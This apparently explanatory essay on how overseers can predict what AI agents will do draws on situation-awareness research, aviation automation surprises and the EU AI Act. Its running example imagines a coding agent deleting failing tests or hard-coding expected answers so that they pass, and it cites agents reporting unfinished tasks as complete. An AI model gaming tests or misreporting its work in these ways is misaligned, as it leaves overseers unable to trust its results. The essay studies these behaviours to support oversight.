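# What overseers must understand about an AI agent's plans beyond its limits

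## Overseers, agents and situation awareness

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools, such as a web browser or command line. An overseer is a person who watches, approves, corrects or stops an agent, and is often also its user. An overseer who knows exactly what an agent is able and allowed to do may still not know what it will do next.

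Suppose a developer at a billing company gives a coding agent the routine job of moving the company's program to the new version of a library that formats dates, and getting the tests to pass. (The tests are short programs that check whether the main program still works.) She has set the agent's permissions so that it can read and edit any file in the project and run the tests, but can't reach the live customer database or publish code. The agent installs the new library and runs the tests. Four fail, and it repairs the code behind two of them. Then it opens the configuration file that controls which tests run, which also holds settings the new library may need. Its next edit may add a missing setting, or it may take the two tests that still fail off the list. If it removes them, all the remaining tests would pass, but the invoices might carry the wrong dates. The agent's permissions allow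 both edits. Should the developer let it continue?

### How an agent runs

The core of such an agent is a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to continue any text it receives. On its own, the model only produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by running it in a loop.

The developer's request supplies the goal. The surrounding program places that goal in the context, which is all the text the model receives at a given moment, including standing instructions, tool descriptions, and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues this text. It often writes working notes first, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, and then a tool call. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, such as the command that runs the tests. The surrounding program executes the call and adds the result,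 called the observation, to the context. The model then receives the longer context and produces the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, when a budget of steps or money runs out, or when somebody stops it.

Each step in this loop depends on observations that do not exist yet. For example, what the agent does after the next test run depends on which tests fail. The model also assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the surrounding program usually draws one at random, so two runs from the same context can diverge. A forecast of the next edit is therefore a guess at a set of probabilities, and a forecast five steps ahead is a guess at many branching paths, most of which the agent will never take.

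### Where a person can step in

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human oversight" to mean the ways people monitor and check an automated system, intervene in its work or overrule it. People can do this at five points in an agent's loop.

A developer can intervene in an agent's work at five points. Before the run, she chooses the wording of the task, the tools and the permissions, but she can rule out only what she thinks of in advance. The second point is the plan, since many agents can produce a plan summary, a statement of intended steps, and wait for approval before acting on it. She might add a line telling the agent to leave the test configuration alone. Third, she can step in at a single action if the surrounding program holds a tool call until she approves it. She then sees the exact command but not the ones that will follow it. Fourth,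 she can read along during the run and interrupt or send a correction, provided she notices the problem in time. Finally, she can inspect the changed files afterwards and discard them. This is easy for code with a saved history, but it is too late for an email that has been sent or a payment that has been made, so she has to prevent those mistakes at one of the four earlier points.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several roles, which Mitchell and colleagues trace to different origins. The operator who must prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, the person who authorises a consequential action comes from debates over autonomous weapons, and the person whose responses become training data comes from machine learning. The developer in the example may fill all three roles while also trying to get her date library updated. Mitchell and colleagues stress that commercial agents ask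 their users for approval during the work, so a user becomes an overseer without being appointed as one.

Testing an agent before its release cannot replace oversight while it runs. Developers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, so no tester can list every sequence of actions in advance, and someone has to judge the steps as the agent takes them. According to Mitchell and colleagues, that person would have to follow the agent's reasoning trace, its plans, the tools it uses and the inputs it passes to them, its exchanges with other software components, and the content it produces, while keeping in mind its goal, current state and earlier actions.

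### Three levels of awareness

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, called what the developer needs "situation awareness" long before language models existed. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) set out the account that much later work starts from. Situation awareness in this sense is a state of knowledge about a changing environment. It is distinct from the process of gathering that knowledge and from the decision a person makes with it, since someone can understand a situation well and still choose badly.

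The lowest of the three levels in Endsley's theory is perception of the relevant elements. The developer has reached it if she has noticed that two tests still fail and that the agent has opened the configuration file. These facts can be hard to notice in several hundred lines of scrolling output.

Comprehension, the second level, means combining the elements and understanding what they mean for one's own goals. The developer has to connect the failing tests with what the file does, and see that editing it could make the tests pass without fixing the underlying problem. A colleague who saw the file name but did not know what the file does would have perception without comprehension.

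Projection, the third level, is foreseeing what will happen in the near future. Here it means the overseer's forecast of what the agent will do and what will follow. The developer might expect the agent to add a setting, rerun the tests and finish. If the agent instead deletes two lines from the test list, there is a projection gap, a difference between what the overseer expected and what the agent did.

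The levels build on one another, so a failure at a lower level undermines those above it. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), which adapts the theory into a model of what an agent's interface should show, describes Endsley's situation awareness as the cumulative result of its levels. Success at the lower levels does not guarantee success at the higher ones. With good perception and fair comprehension, the developer in the example is still looking at an open file with two plausible next edits.

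Critics argue that the concept of situation awareness invites circular reasoning. An investigator sees a bad decision, infers that the operator had lost situation awareness, and then cites that loss to explain the decision. This is a reasonable objection when the outcome is the only evidence. Testing projection is a fairly simple way to avoid the problem, at least in principle. An evaluator can pause the agent before its next step, ask the overseer what that step will be, record the answer, and then let the agent continue. The recorded answer is evidence of the overseer's awareness that doesn't depend on whether the run ends well.

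### Mental models

Endsley names attention and working memory as the main constraints on situation awareness, and mental models as one of the things that help people work around them. A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. It helps someone pick out the two lines that matter from several hundred and predict how the machine will respond to an event. Projection depends on a mental model because even a complete view of a system's present state doesn't include the rule for getting to the next state, so the observer has to supply it.

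In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, for example, Sarter and Woods (1993) collected airline pilots' accounts of the flight management system, the cockpit computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. On the Boeing 737-300, a pilot could program a descent to begin at a certain point, but the computer would start it only if the pilot had also selected an altitude below cruising height on a separate panel. A pilot who has forgotten this condition can read the programmed descent correctly, know that the starting point is a minute away, and confidently expect the nose to drop. Instead, the aircraft flies on level and loses speed. His expectation is wrong because his model of the machine lacks one rule about how two of its parts interact.

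Sarter and Woods write that a pilot who has trouble following and understanding what the automation does will also have trouble anticipating it. They add that poor feedback makes people rely more on their mental models, since a person who cannot see what the system is doing must work it out from an idea of how it functions. Even good instruments need interpretation, because the indications in a cockpit full of automated modes are, they write, a kind of raw data that someone has to make sense of before it becomes information about present or future states.

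The developer is worse placed than the pilot in one respect. An instructor can teach the pilot the descent rule that engineers wrote, but nobody wrote a rule for what the coding agent does when it can't fix two tests. That behaviour comes from the model's training, can shift with the wording of the context, and may change when the vendor replaces the model. The developer has to base her mental model on earlier runs, whatever the vendor has published, and her sense of what a human colleague would do. She can always imagine what a colleague would do, but she has no particular reason to trust that as a guide to the agent's behaviour.

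### The pilots' three questions

Pilots have expressed the same need. In the 1980s, airlines began to fly "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replaced many of the electro-mechanical dials and computers took over much of the flying. Automation researchers have repeated ever since that crews of these aircraft kept asking what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

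Sarter and Woods quote the three questions and credit them to the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener. Their source is *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a NASA report on a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. As Sarter and Woods present them, the questions summarize Wiener's results, so they should not be taken as a count of remarks overheard in cockpits. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) later adds "How did I get into this mode?", which asks about the past, and complaints such as "Unless you stare at it, changes can creep in."

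The three questions roughly match Endsley's three levels. What the system is doing is mostly a matter of perception, and what it will do next is projection. "Why did it do that?" fits comprehension less well, because comprehension in Endsley's theory is about what a situation means for the person's goals, whereas the pilot is asking what caused the machine's behaviour. The developer can understand what a change to the test list would mean for her invoices and have no idea why the agent opened the file. An overseer needs both kinds of comprehension, but understanding the causes of the agent's behaviour is more likely to bear on the next step.

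Woods and Sarter describe what happens when the answers are wrong. The crew comes to hold mistaken beliefs about what the automation "is set up to do", is doing and will do, and is surprised later, when the aircraft behaves in a way that does not fit them. A person can therefore be wrong about what a system will do for some time before anything looks odd.

### Limits, plans and intentions

An agent's limits are whatever restricts what it can or may do, and some are stronger than others. The coding agent cannot reach the customer database because it has no password for it. If the developer had written "do not touch the test configuration", that would also have been a limit, but it would have held only as far as the agent follows instructions. Limits also include things the agent cannot do reliably, such as, perhaps, getting time zones right.

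A plan is the series of steps an agent is set to take towards a goal, whether or not it has stated them. *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error* (Wiener, 1993) describes a case Wiener watched aboard a Boeing 767 that shows how a plan differs from both limits and goal. The crew was preparing to fly from Atlanta to Miami by way of TEPEE, a waypoint near Tampa, but the captain typed TEEPE, which is near Waco, Texas. The flight computer rejected entries in the wrong format, but it accepted TEEPE because that was a real waypoint in the right format. The entry was within the computer's limits and the destination was still Miami, but the plan now went through Texas. The crew caught the mistake at once because the map on their screen showed the route heading west-southwest. Wiener called such automation "dumb and dutiful" because it accepts illogical input and then tries to fly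 it.

That crew had an advantage the developer lacks, because a flight computer stores its route as a list of waypoints that a screen can display. A language-model agent does not necessarily have such a list. It may write one into its context, where the list will influence later steps without determining them, or it may make one tool call after another without stating a plan.

An agent's intention is the goal its behaviour is directed at, together with its plan for reaching that goal. The word is used here to predict behaviour and does not imply consciousness. Engineers have long spoken this way about software. Chen and colleagues drew on a 1995 framework for software agents with three components: beliefs, desires and intentions. In the developer's case, the agent's goal could be a billing program that handles dates correctly or a test run without failures. Both fit everything the agent has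 done so far, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do next, which is what the developer has to decide on. The agent will probably add a missing setting if it has the first goal, but may well delete the two tests if it has the second.

An overseer could try to learn an agent's limits, its current state, the reasons for its last step, its plan, or the goal behind the plan. Designers and researchers offer her displays, plan summaries, explanations, reasoning traces, and interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is computing from its internal activity. Which facts about the agent must she know to predict what it will do, and what can provide them?

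## Why an agent's limits do not reveal its plan

The developer knows her agent's limits better than anything else about it, because she set most of them. But even if she knew all of them, she couldn't say which of the two edits to the configuration file the agent would make next.

### Three kinds of limit

Enforced limits, like the missing database password, apply no matter what the model writes. Engineers can build them outside the agent, for instance by having the operating system confine it to one folder, or in the program that runs the model, which can discard certain tool calls before they run. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call the first external containment and the second internal containment. They distinguish both from alignment, which concerns how the model itself responds to rules and reasons.

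An overseer can conclude from an enforced limit that an agent will not do something, whatever the model's inclinations. She needs to check the barrier, because a copy of a password it relies on, left in an old log file, would let the agent get past it. Even if the barrier holds, she can't conclude from it whether the agent will try or what it will do after an attempt fails.

An instructed limit, such as "leave the test configuration alone", gives an overseer reason only to think that the agent is less likely to edit the configuration. How much less likely depends on how well this agent has followed similar instructions in similar circumstances, which the overseer has to find out separately.

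An agent may well try to do something it can't do, so knowing the limits of its competence doesn't reveal what it plans to do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and when someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. Anyone could have said beforehand that a program can't carry a drink across an office, but that knowledge would not have led them to expect the offer or the attempt to contact security.

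Such limits also change. Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. At the *Wall Street Journal*, however, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An overseer can infer from a limit of competence only that certain kinds of attempts will often fail in settings like those where the agent has been tested.

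Ecological interface design, which researchers first applied to nuclear power plants, displays the limits on a system so that operators don't have to work them out. Chen and colleagues describe such a design for a person supervising several unmanned vehicles. The sooner a vehicle can reach the target, the larger its icon, and the icon's opacity shows how well the vehicle suits the mission. The operator can see at a glance why the software hasn't chosen the nearest vehicle. Another design shows the fuel supply as a block of small squares, with a red line at the level where refuelling becomes necessary, so that the operator can see whether a new plan would cross it.

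According to Chen and colleagues, studies of ecological displays consistently found that they helped operators predict what an agent would do. These findings don't establish that limits alone reveal plans, because the displays also showed other information, such as the quality of the plan revisions that agents proposed. In the vehicle example, the operator also knows roughly what the software is for, which is to send something suitable quickly. Because the operator knows the objective, a display of the constraints is nearly enough to predict the software's choice. The developer, however, could have a perfect display of her agent's constraints and still not know its objective.

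### Possible sequences and probable ones

An agent's enforced limits determine the set of action sequences it could carry out. Knowledge of its plan can be represented as a probability distribution over that set, which gives the likelihood that the agent will follow each sequence. Overseers who know only the limits can assign zero probability to every sequence outside the set, but they can't determine how likely the agent is to follow each sequence inside it.

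Suppose the agent chooses among 10 actions at each of 6 steps. There are 10⁶, or 1,000,000, possible sequences. If the developer forbids one of the actions and enforces the ban, 9⁶, or 531,441, remain. This removes nearly half the possibilities but gives her little of the information she needs to identify one sequence. One bit is the information gained by halving a set of equally likely possibilities. If all the sequences are equally likely, the ban gives her log₂(1,000,000 / 531,441), or 0.9 bits, of the 19.9 bits she needs.

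Now suppose the overseer forbids nothing but understands the agent well enough to narrow each step to two possible actions. That leaves 2⁶, or 64, sequences, for a gain of 13.9 bits. To rule out as many sequences by prohibition, she would have to forbid eight of the ten actions at every step, and the agent probably couldn't do its job.

Real agents don't choose evenly among actions, and this usually makes a ban even less informative. The number of bits a ban provides depends on how likely the agent was to take the forbidden action. If the developer already thought there was only a 1% chance of that at each step, learning that the agent can't do it over six steps provides about 0.09 bits. For example, an agent updating a date library was never likely to open the customer database, so an overseer who knows it lacks the database password learns almost nothing about its next edit. A ban on something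 the agent was about to do is more informative, but the overseer still can't tell from it what the agent will do instead.

Unlike enforced limits, predictions can be wrong. Suppose the developer's pair of candidates contains the agent's actual choice 90% of the time, independently at each step. Her chance of being right six times in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53%. If she allows for errors by spreading the remaining 10% over the other eight actions, her expected gain falls from 13.9 bits to 9.9. That is still about eleven times her gain from the ban, but it is not guaranteed.

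Bits also don't measure harm. Even if a forecast that the agent will leave the customer database alone is 99% reliable, the overseer would be foolish to give up the password barrier for it. She has good reason to want a guarantee where a single mistake would do great harm, even if the guarantee supplies few bits.

Limits come close to revealing the plan only when they leave the agent few possible sequences of actions, as when it can do nothing but run the tests and report the results. They reveal less as the agent gets more room to choose, and people generally give agents that room because they want them to use it.

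### From actions to goals and back

An overseer can't assign probabilities to a million sequences one by one. Instead, people guess the goal and work out what someone with that goal would do. This takes two inferences in opposite directions, and roboticists have studied how they differ.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines the two properties mathematically. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it, so legibility depends on P(goal given actions). Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, so predictability depends on P(actions given goal). A longer treatment, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), illustrates both with the example of making coffee. Someone who sees a person pour beans into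 a grinder infers that the person will end up with coffee, while someone who knows that the person wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder.

Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that predictability and legibility can contradict each other. When a robot hand reaches for a green object with a red one beside it, an observer who knows that the target is green expects the hand to go straight there. But for much of the way, a straight reach would suit the red object nearly as well. If the hand swings wide, away from the red object, the target becomes obvious early on, though nobody who knew the target would have expected the detour. Such exaggeration helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) capped how far the robot could depart from expected motion. Legibility rose within the cap, but beyond it novice observers became confused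 and less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

The model behind this work assumes that observers expect efficiency. Each trajectory has a cost, such as its length, and its probability falls exponentially as the cost rises. That gives P(actions given goal). Bayes' rule then reverses the direction:

P(goal given actions) ∝ P(actions given goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how probable the goal seemed before the robot moved. A goal becomes less probable when the robot's motion so far would have been an inefficient way to approach it.

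The same arithmetic works for the coding agent, here with invented numbers. Suppose the developer starts out 80% confident that the agent's behaviour is directed at correct dates and 20% confident that it is directed at a test run without failures. She thinks an agent with the first goal would open the configuration file at this point 30% of the time, and an agent with the second 60% of the time. Once the agent opens the file, her probability for the second goal rises from 20% to 33%. She can then use the updated probabilities to forecast the next edit. If an agent with the first goal would delete the tests 2% of the time and one with the second 70% of the time, the overall chance of deletion is about 25%. The permissions she gave the agent do not affect this estimate, because they allow the deletion under either goal.

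If the agent then deletes the tests, the probability that it has the second goal rises to 95%. The deletion is the clearest evidence of the agent's goal so far, but it is also what the overseer wanted to prevent. An overseer who relies on actions to reveal goals may not learn the goal until the agent has done the harm.

Knowing an agent's goal wouldn't reveal its plan either. Dragan and Srinivasa call it a key challenge to find the cost function that each observer expects a robot to minimise, even though they were working with arms, for which path length is a sensible first guess. It is much less clear what a language-model agent minimises, if anything. It might make the fewest edits, or repeat whatever pattern was common in its training. A developer who was certain that the agent was trying to produce correct dates could still be surprised that it had rewritten half the billing program to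 do so.

### Testing each kind of knowledge

An ordinary quiz can test whether an overseer knows an agent's limits. Can the agent send email? Does it need approval to delete a file? How often does it get time zones right? The permission settings contain the answers to the first two questions, and an evaluator can get the third from the agent's record on similar tasks. The overseer can take the quiz before the agent starts work.

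A test of projection has to take place during the task. Endsley's *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* examined the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which the evaluator briefly freezes a simulation, asks operators about the situation, and compares their answers with the true state of affairs. The freezes come at random moments, so operators can't easily prepare for the questions, and two studies indicated that the interruptions were not intrusive. Asking people afterwards is less reliable, according to a description of the method titled *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, because they forget, reconstruct what they must have known and generalise too much. Hindsight would be a particular problem with agents, because once an agent has deleted the tests, most people will feel that they saw it coming.

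With an agent, the evaluator can pause a tool call while the overseer predicts what it will do, and should also ask how sure she is. A reasonable score is her surprise at the outcome, measured in bits, where lower is better. If she gave a deletion a 25% chance and it happens, she scores 2 bits, while a colleague who gave it 5% scores 4.3. Researchers who study explanations measure much the same ability, which they call simulatability.

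If a coding agent runs the tests after nearly every edit, an overseer who always predicts that it will run them will score well without understanding anything. The evaluator should therefore compare the overseer's score with that of a simple rule. Because the agent's steps are partly random, a single outcome is also weak evidence about whether the overseer's probabilities are accurate. The evaluator can restart the agent from the same context many times and count how often it deletes the tests.

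Someone could get every quiz question right and still do no better than the simple rule on the second test. So a certificate showing that an overseer has studied an agent's documentation is evidence of only one kind of knowledge.

### What Article 14 asks overseers to understand

European law has so far concentrated on the first kind. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These are, roughly, systems in regulated products where safety is at stake and systems for listed uses in fields such as employment, education and migration. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. Overseers must also be able to monitor its operation, interpret its output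 correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Article 14 does not mention a system's plans, goals or intentions. Its phrase "intended purpose" refers to the use the provider has in mind. The closest it comes is the monitoring clause, which refers to detecting "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". To detect unexpected performance in an agent, overseers need some forecast of its behaviour. Baum and colleagues read the phrase, for agents, as concerning patterns across many actions rather than single ones. A lawyer could go further and argue that overseers must be shown what an agent is about to do, based on the general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use, or on the rule that oversight measures must match its level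 of autonomy. The wording leaves room for that argument but doesn't state the duty.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents, in which a provider can make an agent's behaviour understandable to people in real time and somebody can halt or reverse what it does. They also find a gap between the duties of providers and those of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers which measures to take. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee the system, but the Act does not clearly oblige them to carry out the provider's measures.

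Compliance guidance also tends to focus on limits. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. An overseer with that inventory would know everything the agent can act on, but could still be wrong about what it will do next. The paper also concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An overseer could not tell from the inventory alone whether an agent's behaviour drifts in this way.

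As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The regulation's stated reasons include the late preparation of the technical standards that providers need to comply. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. Gardhouse and colleagues note that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and a tool for updating a date library is unlikely to count as high-risk.

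### Rules set in advance

Perhaps the law is right to concentrate on limits. If an agent acts too fast for anyone to follow, nobody can meet a requirement to predict its actions, and it would be better to decide beforehand what the agent may do.

Baum and colleagues develop this position with the example of an agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, processing dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would take up the time the agent was supposed to save the leader, but if she only reviews overall patterns later, the harm may already have happened. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated systems into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep up, because attention drifts and people get used to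 anomalies. Overseers should therefore shift their effort to the stages before and after the agent acts.

The group leader writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. It sets out the purposes of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to her. After the run, she reviews what the agent did and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues present this process as a complement to intervening during the run, since the hand-back conditions determine when she intervenes.

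The argument for limits is sound when every outcome they permit is acceptable, because it then doesn't matter how likely each outcome is or whether the agent surprises its overseer. A coding agent that works on a disposable copy of the project, with no network connection, comes close to this, since the worst it can do is waste an afternoon. But that stops being true when the developer copies the agent's work into the real billing program, because she then has to notice that two tests are missing.

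Limits fail when each action is acceptable but their combined effect is not. In the correspondence example, the agent has a good reason for declining each meeting, either because the slot is taken or because the topic is marginal. Over a week, though, most of the refusals fall on students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares about mentoring and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal gave her reason to object. She can't prevent it by banning particular actions, since she wants the agent to decline some meetings. She could cap the number of student requests it declines in a week, but only if she had anticipated the problem.

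Gaps in the rules cause trouble even over a single step. Suppose the developer makes the configuration file read-only. The agent can no longer remove the two failing tests from the list or add the missing setting, which may have been the correct repair. It can still edit the tests themselves. If she locks those too, it can write code that recognises the dates in the tests and returns the expected answers. Each lock blocks only a route she thought of. Gardhouse and colleagues make the same point about emergency shutdowns, which work only if somebody has specified the triggering events in advance. Setting rules beforehand spares an overseer from judging what the agent will probably do, but she has to think of everything harmful it could do, which may be harder when the agent has many tools.

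Baum and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a complete list of boundaries, so their agenda also includes values, and they want the group leader to revise it after each inspection. This is a sensible way to handle gaps, but a value like "protect time for students" has an effect only if the agent acts on it, while a boundary can be a barrier that holds whatever the model does. To rely on values, the group leader again needs to know how the agent is likely to behave.

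They also acknowledge that a documented agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. Their framework requires, among other things, that a person can compare an agent's conduct with the agenda, and they doubt that current systems meet its requirements. They cite a test of deployed agents that found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported unfinished tasks as complete. They argue that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current systems can't support it, organisations should delay deploying those agents.

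## What goes wrong when overseers misjudge limits or plans

The developer who sees her agent open the configuration file has to decide whether to stop it. Stopping costs her something, because she has to read the file, work out what the agent was doing and set it going again. Letting it continue may cost more. Call the probability that the next step does harm p, the cost of that harm H, and the cost of stopping c. If stopping would prevent the harm, she should stop the agent when

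p × H > c

Suppose an overseer would need 15 minutes to stop an agent and ten hours to correct a batch of misdated invoices. She should stop the agent whenever the chance that it will misdate the invoices is above 2.5%, because 15 minutes is 2.5% of ten hours. If the chance is 25% but she estimates it at 1%, she will let the agent continue, even though the rest of her reasoning is sound.

Overseers can get that number wrong by misjudging what the agent is able or allowed to do, or what it is about to do.

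### Too much reliance and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished two ways people rely on automation badly. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

Misuse often begins with a correct observation. Suppose the coding agent has updated forty display formats without a mistake, and the developer sensibly stops reading those edits closely. The agent then moves on to code that converts between time zones, which it gets wrong one time in five. She assumes it is as reliable on this code as it was on display formats, so her p is too low. She doesn't read the new edits closely either, and the wrong dates go out to customers.

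Parasuraman and Riley list factors that affect how well people monitor automation, including their workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how noticeable the signs of its state are. Those signs are hard to notice with a coding agent, because its edits look much the same whether they are right or wrong.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms. According to Parasuraman and Riley, designers often cause them by forgetting how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 agent actions, of which 10 are harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. Since 2% of 9,990 is about 200, the overseer gets about 209 alarms, of which only 9 are real. She will soon notice that she is nearly always right to dismiss an alarm unread. If she dismisses them all, she also lets through the nine harmful actions the monitor caught. She can also underuse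 the agent itself, by redoing work it does well because it once failed at something else.

Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for human performance. The operator is then left with whatever was not automated. This can promote both misuse and disuse, so a misjudged limit is not always the overseer's own fault.

### Boundaries that are not there

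The most dangerous mistake about a limit is to believe in one that doesn't exist, because the overseer then assigns zero probability to the agent doing what the limit would prevent. The expected harm from that action is also zero, however severe the harm would be, so she sees no reason to stop the agent. Evidence won't change her mind either, because under Bayes' rule a probability of zero stays at zero. A developer who is certain that her agent can't publish code will dismiss a log line about a public website as noise. Few people are literally certain, but someone who puts the chance at one in a million will act in much the same way for a long time.

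Overseers can easily make this mistake with permission settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system. Users who tire of approving commands can write an allow-rule, which permits all commands of a certain form. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had created such a rule by hand as of June 2026, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command outright. Another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing any command, because an interpreter runs whatever program it receives.

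The wording is unclear about whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly half of those users had given their agent something close to free rein; otherwise, about a quarter had.

A user who allows Python probably wants her test scripts to run without a prompt each time. Because the rule names one program, she may well think it permits only one tool, but it lets the agent do almost anything she could do from her own keyboard. It is hard to know how many users make this mistake, because Anthropic counted the rules but not how users understood them. Some surely understood the risk and accepted it. In the same data, 62% of users had either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode, whose users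 could hardly have thought the checks were still in place.

The effect of a rule can also depend on the agent's mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode an automatic check reviews the agent's actions, and the program suspends the broadest allow-rules so that commands can't skip the check. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A user who returns to manual approval for more control over a delicate job may therefore have less control, because an old rule that allows Python commands will let them run with neither the check nor a prompt.

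### Mode errors and automation surprise

Human-factors researchers use the term "mode error" for an action that is correct for one mode but taken while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods cite the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before, his selection also switched it into a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, and the automation maintained the chosen speed by losing height, regardless of the altitude constraints in its program. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot didn't know how close he was to the previous target, in which case he would have expected no mode change and had no particular reason to look for one. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

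Sarter and Woods note that with simpler devices, losing track of the mode had consequences only when the operator acted. Newer automation can act for long stretches without instructions, so an operator can now also err by failing to intervene.

Most automation surprises end less badly. Wiener's study of Boeing 757 crews found that about 55% of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Sarter and Woods then surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline to find out what the surprises were. The 135 who replied averaged 944 hours on that aircraft. The largest group of problems concerned the modes that manage climbs and descents. In 25 reports, pilots said they couldn't picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes couldn't anticipate or understand what the computer did to stay on it. Another 28 reports described mode changes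 that no pilot had commanded. Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with problems to report were perhaps more likely to do so, so the counts are a better guide to the kinds of surprise than to how often they occur.

One crew reported another programmed descent that didn't start. Air traffic control had told the pilots to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and they didn't change the cruise altitude stored in the computer. By the time they had worked out why the aircraft was still flying level, its speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. They then started the descent themselves, and the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path. The speed rose to the maximum limit, and air traffic control received an alert. The crew had failed to predict both that the computer wouldn't start the descent and that it would later descend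 so fast to make up for the delay.

Pilots can't report gaps in their knowledge that they don't know about, so Sarter and Woods supplemented the survey by having 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 in regular service, and six had almost finished training on it. The scenario mixed routine tasks with rarer events and questions about what the automation would do next. Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route.

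The pilots did much worse on the rarer events. Before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how to abort the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, this system pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Three of them saw their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly. Of the four who included the step, one thought of it as standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. Only five pilots expected both of the main indications their display would show during the take-off run.

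The pilots described the aborted take-off rather than performing it. Two of them said they would hold the throttles back by hand, just in case. Sarter and Woods doubt they would have done so in reality, because a pilot who doesn't understand the system is unlikely to anticipate the need. One participant remarked afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can go for years without finding such a gap in their knowledge, because they can get by with a few familiar methods and rarely face the situations that would expose it. An overseer who has watched an agent complete a hundred routine jobs is in a similar position and may be just as confident.

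During the approach, the experimenters also switched off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The corresponding symbols disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, and some pilots took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods conclude that removing something from a display may be a poor way to announce a fault. This should worry the developer, because a test that her agent removes from the list produces no message.

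In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour by aircraft automation. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the case. An average would hide that range, and any single score for how well an overseer understands an agent would probably hide similar variation.

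### Out of the loop

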